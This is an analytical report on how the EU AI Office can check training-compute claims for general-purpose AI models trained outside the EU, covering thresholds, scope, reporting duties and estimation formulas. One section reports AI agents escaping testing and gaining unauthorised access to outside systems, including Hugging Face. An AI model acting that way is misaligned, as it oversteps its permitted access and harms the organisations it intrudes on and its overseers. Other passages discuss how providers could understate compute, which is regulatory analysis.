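# EU AI Office powers to verify compute claims for general-purpose AI models trained outside the EU

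## Training compute and why the EU counts it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply wherever the model was trained. Providers must state how much computation went into training, and a model trained with more than a set amount is presumed to fall under the strictest rules.

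The European Commission enforces the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese, so the Office has to assess compute figures for training done on machines and by staff outside the EU, and it usually gets those figures from the companies themselves.

### What the number measures

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of these steps. A program feeds the network a batch of data, calculates the error in the output, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce that error, often repeating this cycle millions of times. Training compute is the total number of operations, like the distance on a car's odometer,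 whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise is a speed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate, as an example, the training compute of an image generator whose developer had reported 200,000 hours of chip time on A100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. A total of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times larger, and on the same assumptions 10,000 of those chips would need about eleven weeks to reach it.

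The EU counts training compute differently for two decisions. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether it belongs in the strictest class, the EU uses cumulative compute, which under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers all the activities intended to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training (the main run on bulk data), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. A model's cumulative total may therefore be noticeably larger than the total used for the first decision.

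### Why compute stands in for capability

The EU's main concern is what a model can do. The Act reserves its strictest class for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a regulator can't easily measure capabilities before a model is released, and the preamble says that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market and in use.

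Before training ends, a provider can know whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because a large training run takes planning and the provider sets aside the chips beforehand. Compute also combines model size and the quantity of training data into one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and chips, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because of its link with benchmark scores.

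The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in the guidelines and adds that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. Compute can overstate how general a model is, since a weather model or a speech transcriber might take 10^24 FLOP to train and still do only one job. It can also understate a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. That is why the preamble describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold that should move over time.

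Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one, seems to me the more awkward case for the EU.

When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. A distilled model could therefore have much of the ability of a model trained on 10^26 FLOP while its provider correctly reports a figure far below 10^25. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission place a model in the strictest class on grounds other than compute.

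### The two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose the number after estimating that eight models with roughly a billion parameters each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It changed the value it had proposed in its public consultation after deciding that small models from universities and research nonprofits were unrepresentative. Outside experts convened by the Commission's research arm also contributed (JRC, 2025). The test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold falls outside the definition if it performs a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model below it falls inside. The guidelines do not bind providers,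 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Above 10^23, a provider must

- keep technical documentation, including the compute figure, for the AI Office;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. The rules cover many models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

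The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

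A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite its compute. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so an understated figure can help a provider even when that figure is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

Companies have the most reason to understate their compute when they are just over the threshold. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations could avoid all the systemic-risk duties by reporting 9 × 10^24, and the difference is smaller than the 30% margin of error that the guidelines accept for estimates. A company that has plainly used fifty times the threshold gains little by understating its total.

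### The Commission's powers

The Commission alone can enforce these duties. The AI Office does the monitoring and investigating, while formal decisions are the Commission's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act, sets out four powers:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and require access for the purpose.
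- Under Article 93, it can request measures from the provider, from steps towards compliance up to withdrawing the model from the market.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All four powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The Digital Omnibus did not delay them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, but it added a separate article on inspections. The same firm reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has already used one of these powers, sending its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports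 the Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) and can alert it to models that the panel believes pose systemic risk.

### Three levels of verification

In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent EU leaders an open letter on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter's complaint that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and its call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use. "Verify" can mean several things, which differ greatly in what they would detect.

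The least demanding form of verification is to receive the provider's estimate. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its training compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. The AI Office then knows what the provider claims but has not tested it, and the provider may be fined if the claim proves false.

A consistency check goes further by comparing the figure with other information. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its documents show that it used 20,000 A100 chips for 100 days. At the peak speed in the Commission's example, those chips could have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The reported figure is correct only if the chips averaged roughly 17% of peak, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask why. But if the chip count, dates and total all come from the provider, the check will miss a careful false report, because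 the provider can adjust every number to fit.

Information from outside the company is harder for the company to arrange in advance, but it can be very imprecise. Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Such a method could expose a tenfold understatement but could not settle a case near the threshold, where disputes are most likely.

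The most demanding level is comparison with independent physical records, such as usage logs from the company that rents out the chips, or delivery records and electricity readings for a data centre. A provider cannot rewrite records that someone else holds. But an electricity reading can show that thousands of chips were busy for three months without showing which model they were training, so an investigator would also have to match the physical records to the provider's own account of the run.

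### Where the models come from

Physical records are kept where the chips are, and for models above 10^25 FLOP that is seldom the EU. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at or above the threshold. By the home country of the developer, they divide as follows:

| Developer's home | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection |
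| China | 4 | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei |
| EU (France) | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

The American total includes models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, also outside the EU. The list runs only to about mid-2025, so its count is a minimum. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. It rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. The rest are low-precision or speculative, often because the developer published too little for a direct calculation. The AI Office can't yet demand full compliance for most of these models, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 meet the rules.

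The number of models above the threshold has almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

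The number of models has grown, but the range of countries developing them has not widened. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and finds that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

A developer's nationality does not prove where it trained a model. Mistral could rent chips in Virginia, and an American company could train in Finland, though the second case is probably uncommon given where the hardware is. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* indicate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries, including the EU's 27 members. According to the same source, the world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee.

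## Which models trained abroad the AI Act covers

The AI Act covers models trained abroad through Article 2(1)(a), which applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a "third country" (a non-member). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left that provision unchanged. The AI Office can therefore question a compute figure even if the model was trained entirely in Texas. But someone must have placed the model on the EU market, and most hard cases depend on whether anyone has done so, and who.

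### What counts as placing on the market

Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot or download can count.

The European Commission's guidelines list the usual routes. A company places a model on the market when it first lets people in the EU

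- send requests to the model through an API, an interface that other software can call;
- download it from a public repository or as part of a software library;
- run it through a cloud service, or on their own servers from a copy;
- use it inside the company's own product, such as a web chatbot or a phone app.

Under the last route, a company that sells a chatbot but not the underlying model has still placed the model on the market. The API route matters most for verification, because the model never has to enter the EU. If a developer trains and hosts a model in Texas and lets programmers in Lyon send it requests, the EU has jurisdiction over the model, but the chips, logs and engineers stay in Texas.

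A company that puts its name on a model another firm trained for it is the provider, and is responsible for the compute figure even though the other firm measured it. A website that only hosts a developer's upload is not the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before release.

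### Models still in training

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, including the company's own use in the EU. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The duties for models with systemic risk start before release, although Article 2(8), read alone, would keep a training run outside the Act until then. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. The provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends.

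In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) separates whether the Act covers a model from what the provider of a covered model owes for the period before release. This distinction helps but leaves a gap, because only a company that places its model on the market is a provider, and a company still training its model is not obviously one yet. In its guidelines, the Commission relies on intention and expects notification from companies that are training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". If the company drops the project, or decides never to sell the model in the EU, it is hard to see what duty remains.

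The Commission also reads the word "model" broadly. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so a fine-tuned update is not a new model with its own documentation file. The Commission does not say so explicitly, but an unreleased version could therefore already be covered if it comes from the same run as a model on sale in the EU. The company could then hardly refuse to discuss that version's compute by saying it was still in development.

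### Research models

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until the developer places them on the market. Article 2(6) has no such end point, but it covers only models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

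Pistillo reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, because the word "sole" rules out a model with several purposes and Recital 25 keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act. The recital also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until release or first use. The Act defines neither kind, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product-oriented.

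Applied to AI, that distinction would exempt a small model that researchers trained to misbehave so they could study the fault, but not work on better training pipelines or more efficient use of chips.

Pistillo names some of the analogy's weak points. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is still accepted as science. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. A finding from pure research may also end up in a later commercial model. If scale matters, a training run above 10^25 FLOP could hardly count as laboratory work. If only purpose matters, a developer could try to argue that the run was research, but it would have to show that it never meant to use the model for anything else.

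Publishing a model exposes researchers to more legal risk than training one. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the drafters did not consider that researchers often post models and code on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside their papers. Researchers who do so may have to follow the same rules as Meta or Google. The Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes uploading it for download, which is consistent with this concern.

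Researchers can argue that the Act doesn't cover a model they release, because supply must happen in the course of a commercial activity. But non-profit bodies can also meet that test. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, this depends on factors such as how regularly they supply products and what they intend. It is therefore uncertain whether a single upload by a university in Toronto would count. A company that gives its weights away to win customers for its other services meets the test much more clearly.

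### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and a company may never release some models. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no equivalent clause, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use.

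In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is "essential" to a product or service the company offers to outsiders, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. For example, if an American company builds a model only for internal use and screens applicants for jobs in Dublin with it, the model is covered because that use affects people's rights in the EU. The model would not be covered if the company used it only to summarise meetings for staff in California.

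The wording of Article 2(1)(a) offers an argument for excluding internal models altogether. It covers AI *systems* that are placed on the market or put into service, but it covers general-purpose AI *models* only if they are placed on the market. Pistillo responds that staff seldom use a bare model. They use it inside a system with an interface, tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that, oddly, the opposite reading would cover in-house systems built on weak, narrow models but not those built on the strongest general ones.

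I find the answer persuasive for a company whose staff in Paris use the system, but much weaker for a model that stays abroad.

"Putting into service" for one's own use covers only use in the Union. Most of Pistillo's cases depend on a link to the EU, such as a foreign developer giving its European staff access to an internal coding tool, or sending them research results that the tool produced outside the EU. A developer that keeps the tool and its output in California has a good argument that it is outside the Act.

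The Act may still cover such a developer, depending on how the Commission's word "essential" is read. Suppose a company trains a model on 10^26 FLOP in the United States, never sells it, and distils it into a small model that it sells in Europe. A distilled model's total leaves out the larger model's compute, so the provider can truthfully report a low figure, and the Commission has no right to the high one if the large model is outside the Act. But if making the small model is an internal process "essential" to providing the product, the large model is itself on the market and its provider must account for the 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines do not settle whether making the small model is essential in this sense. The small model could not have existed without the large one, which favours coverage, but "essential for providing" a product might equally mean essential to running it from day to day.

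### Models kept out of the EU

A developer can stay outside the Act by not supplying its model in the EU. If it releases a model in the United States first and in Europe months later, the duties triggered by release start with the European release.

A developer outside the EU can be covered by the AI Act because another company sells a product built on its model there. Suppose an American developer licenses its model to a software firm in Seoul, which puts it in an app and sells the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the American developer is the provider even though it never dealt with a European customer. To avoid this, the developer must have excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in products meant for the EU, and simply not advertising in Europe would not meet that standard.

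If the developer has excluded the EU and the Korean firm sells there anyway, the Korean firm becomes the provider. It then has to document how much compute went into a training run that it did not carry out and may know almost nothing about. This is probably the worst arrangement for the AI Office, because the developer has the records the Korean firm needs but has no duty as provider.

The guidelines give no example of a provider withdrawing a model from the EU after release, but the definition of placing on the market depends on the first supply, which a later withdrawal cannot undo. A provider that pulled its model from the EU after the AI Office questioned its compute would still have been the provider while the model was available there, and withdrawal would not erase any failure to notify during that time. It is less clear how long the provider must keep updating its documentation after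 its last European customer leaves. If it had released the weights for download, copies would remain in use after the withdrawal.

### Models that another firm modifies

Many companies train existing models further, but not all of them become providers by doing so. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The test applies to firms that are independent of the original provider, since a provider's own further training counts as part of the same model.

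The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same documents takes more operations for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

The modifier often does not know the original figure, and many developers do not publish it. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

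| Original model | Original training compute | One-third test if the figure is known | Test if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | about 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the second row, the test is sixty times stricter for a modifier who does not know the compute figure. An original provider's compute claim therefore affects other companies too. If the provider understates the figure, modifiers who rely on it may take on duties they do not have.

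A firm that passes the test has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The total can also cross 10^25 when neither company's share does. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a Canadian firm starts from the weights and adds 4 × 10^24. The addition is 44% of the original, so the Canadian firm is the provider of the new version. The guidelines count the compute used to train the original weights toward the cumulative total, which comes to 1.3 × 10^25. Even if both firms reported honestly, the Canadian firm's legal position depends on a number that only the Chinese developer can support with records.

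The European Commission says few modifications are currently large enough to meet the test. In its *General FAQ*, it expects the vast majority of developers who build on existing models to avoid the extra duties. For example, a Berlin start-up that adapts a Chinese model using 1% of the original compute is not the model's provider. The Chinese developer is the provider if it made the model available in the EU, and questions about the training run go to it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear who modified it, and the Commission would look at who controls the weights.

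### Models from before August 2025

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives providers of models placed on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline depends on when the model first reached the EU market, so a company that trained a model in 2024 and released it in Europe in October 2025 gets no extra time.

The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so the transition covers an older model throughout its lifecycle. A provider that launched a model on 1 August 2025 and has since fine-tuned it several times can still wait until 2027 to comply. A provider that launched a model two days later with the same compute had to comply at once and has faced the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026. A new large pre-training run creates a new model, which the transition does not cover.

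The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from its AI Act help desk, describe the Act as applying to older models *from* 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) instead requires providers to take the necessary steps *by* then, which suggests that they should already be preparing. The difference is small for the AI Office, because under either wording it can't yet fault a provider for an incomplete file on an older model.

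By 2027 there may be less evidence of how much compute older models used. The usage logs from a 2023 run could well be gone before anyone is entitled to ask for them, and the engineers may have left. The Commission has said that it will not require providers to retrain older models where that is impossible, and that providers may explain gaps in what they know about their training data, but it made no similar allowance for compute.

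### The dispute over escaped agents

During testing in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that by September lawyers doubted how far the EU's powers extended over models that escape from testing. On 14 October, Luca Bertuzzi's Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of both companies and the uncertainty over whether the Act covers such models. By then the AI Office had sent both companies information requests.

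Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays two legal positions from the Euronews report. In one, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market, and he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service because it had escaped. He thought the law's drafters never had such escapes in mind.

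A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, citing the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform with customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

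Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. Placing on the market requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplied anything when the agent broke out. The exception for testing in real-world conditions also gives the Commission little support. The Act describes a real-world testing plan as a document setting out a test's objectives, methods and duration, which suggests a deliberate trial rather than an accident.

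The claim that nobody foresaw the problem is weaker. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines already listed a model's "(self-)exfiltration", meaning copying its own parameters out of the developer's control, among the serious incidents that providers of models with systemic risk must report. But the Commission wrote those guidelines, not the legislature. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on versions of models already for sale in the EU, because under its broad reading the provider would have placed those models on the market before the tests began.

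*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes a position between the two, concluding that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

The outcome will affect compute claims as well as security. If the official is right, an escape could let the AI Office demand the training records of a model that nobody in Europe can buy. Under Scannell's reading, the developer of an unreleased model could refuse. No court has ruled on the question. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

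## What a provider must report about training compute

A provider covered by the AI Act may have to state its training compute in up to three places. It must keep technical documentation under Article 53, unless its model is open-source and exempt. It must notify the Commission under Article 52 if its model reaches 10^25 FLOP. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments companies can use to comply, it also records the figure in the detail a standard form requires. Only the notification reaches the AI Office without a request. The other records stay with the provider, which is outside the EU for most large models.

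### The technical documentation

Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must report the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP), the training time, "other relevant details related to the training" and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. This list is binding law, unlike the Commission's guidelines and the Code. But it does not mention chips, data centres or usage logs, specify how precise the FLOP figure must be, or require the provider to explain how it arrived at the number.

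The AI Office could argue that the phrase "other relevant details" covers chip type, because a FLOP figure means little without it. A provider could reply that the annex scales the file to "the size and risk profile of the model" and that the drafters would have named hardware if they had wanted it. That reply is weaker for a model with systemic risk, but the second part of the annex, which applies only to those models, adds evaluation results, adversarial testing and system architecture, and nothing on compute. On paper, a provider that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore has the same duty to document its compute as one that used 2 × 10^23.

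The annex does require the model's parameter count and the number of data points in its training data. Together they allow a rough calculation of training compute without any information about the chips.

Under *Article 53*, as it stood in the European Commission's web edition in July 2026, the provider draws up this file so that it can hand it over on request. A provider can therefore hold a file with a wrong figure for years before the AI Office reads it.

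### The notification under Article 52

*Article 52* requires the two-week notification to contain the "information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". The European Commission's guidelines specify only the two-figure estimate and the method behind it, not the number, type or location of the chips.

Article 52 is written for providers that accept they have crossed the threshold, since the information they send is meant to show that they have. A provider that puts its model at 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, sends nothing. The AI Office cannot tell from the lack of a notification whether the provider estimated carefully, carelessly or dishonestly, or made no estimate at all. The guidelines expect every provider to estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to monitor actual use throughout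 the model's lifecycle. They don't require providers to report the results to anyone.

An early notification also contains a forecast. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues judged that developers can usually be sure of crossing the threshold about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. At that stage, the length of the run and the speed the chips will achieve are still projections. The researchers therefore proposed a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. They also recommended that providers report the training duration, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that officials could redo the calculation. The guidelines' notification rules include neither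 proposal.

Providers that contest their model's place in the strictest class are likely to send the AI Office more information. Under the guidelines, a provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities is "strongly advised" to include the model's architecture, parameter count and number of training examples. A provider that accepts the classification has no such reason to volunteer these details, so the AI Office may learn less about its model's compute.

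### The Model Documentation Form

The most detailed account comes from signatories of the Code. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), they commit to documenting everything on a standard form, though they need not use the form itself, and to keeping old versions until ten years after the model reaches the market. For the AI Office, the *Model Documentation Form* has rows for

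- the amount of training compute, measured or estimated, to two significant figures;
- the method behind that figure;
- the training time in calendar days and in chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure;
- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours;
- the number of parameters and the size of the training data, each to two significant figures.

Chip-days are the number of chips multiplied by the days each one ran. Dividing them by the calendar days gives the average number of chips in use, so a signatory discloses roughly how much hardware it used. Rounding to one significant figure means an entry of 3 × 10^5 chip-days can represent anything from 250,000 to 350,000.

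The form has no row for chip utilisation, so that number appears only if the provider includes it in the description of its method. The form also has no row for the data centre, its country or the cloud company that rented out the chips. Signatories promise to protect the documented information from alteration and keep it as evidence, but that promise covers the entries on the form, not the machine logs used to compile them.

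The energy row is sometimes a separate check on compute. But a provider that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from its computational resources, and the energy figure then only restates the compute figure in other units. If a cloud company withholds the necessary data, the provider may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks.

National authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the compute, so they could not tell 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from 4 × 10^25. Companies that build on the model receive no compute figure through the form, which helps explain why firms that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took.

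| | Annex XI file | Article 52 notification | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares it | All providers except those of exempt open models | Providers whose models reach 10^25 FLOP | Signatories of the Code |
| When the AI Office gets it | On request | Within two weeks | On request |
| Compute figure | Yes, no set precision | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
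| Estimation method | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Not listed | Not listed | Chip-days by type |
| Training site | Not listed | Not listed | No row |
| Raw usage logs | Not listed | Not listed | No row |

### Which operations count

Two companies could train identical models and still report different totals if they disagreed about which operations to include. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies the preamble's broad definition of cumulative compute to the common cases, with a warning that the list of exclusions may change:

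| Activity | Counts toward the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger parent model in distillation | No |
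| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

A merged model can exceed the threshold without any new training. If a provider combines two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model has a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

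A provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. But if an experiment in generating synthetic data fails and the provider discards all the results, none of that compute counts, and a provider that starts again counts only the second attempt. An outsider observing the chips would see the same work in both cases, and only the provider's own records would distinguish them.

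The exclusion for public synthetic data is probably too generous. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate such data because the data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense when a developer downloads text that a stranger generated, but much less sense when the developer generated the text itself and knows exactly how much compute that took. Read literally, the exclusion lets a provider near the threshold avoid counting the compute used to create a dataset by publishing it.

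A provider that distills a smaller model from a larger parent model does not count the compute used to train the parent, but does count the compute used to generate private training text with it. Generating a token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two operations for each of the parent's parameters, so a parent with a trillion parameters that generates a trillion tokens performs about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of the threshold, but small compared with the 10^26 or more operations that training the parent may have taken.

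The figure in a provider's file may also be smaller than the cumulative total that decides the model's classification, because for models without systemic risk the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates parameters. A provider could therefore truthfully report 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose cumulative total, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data, is 9.9 × 10^24. The AI Office would have to request the cumulative total to see how close the model is to the strictest class.

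Erben and colleagues argued that each definition a regulator adopts gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the compute count. They expected the definition of "cumulative compute" to need frequent reassessment as training methods change.

### Two ways to calculate the total

Providers may estimate training compute by any method. The European Commission's guidelines describe two, one based on the chips and one based on the model.

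The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where

- C is the training compute in FLOP;
- N is the number of chips;
- L is how long they ran, in seconds;
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second;
- U is the average utilisation, which must be the share of that peak the chips actually achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If it used several types of chip, it takes a weighted average for H.

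A provider can read N and L from its scheduling records. H comes from the chip's specifications but depends on the number format, because the guidelines require providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and a chip can perform more low-precision operations in a second. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers. A provider that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but used the 16-bit peak would understate its total unless it corrected U to match.

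U is the hardest of the four to determine. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was busy, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing only 40% of its peak operations. The Commission assumed 50% in both of its hardware examples. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically require assuming a utilisation rate, which can make them less accurate.

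The architecture-based method counts the operations that the training itself required. In general, the provider multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models this reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. The six comes from the two halves of a training pass. In the forward half, the network uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward half, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is roughly two plus four.

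The Commission offers the 6 × P × D approximation only for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count gives too high a figure. D must also include repetition. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the total 164 times too low. The Model Documentation Form has a row for the size of the dataset, but the number of repetitions would have to come from the provider's description of its training process.

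The formula also leaves out much of the compute used after pre-training. In some post-training methods, the model generates many answers and learns from the better ones, but 6 × P × D doesn't count the compute used to generate them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the total compute for its R1 model on post-training. At that ratio, a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would total about 1.06 × 10^25, so a provider that reported only the pre-training run would report a figure below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even though the model exceeds it.

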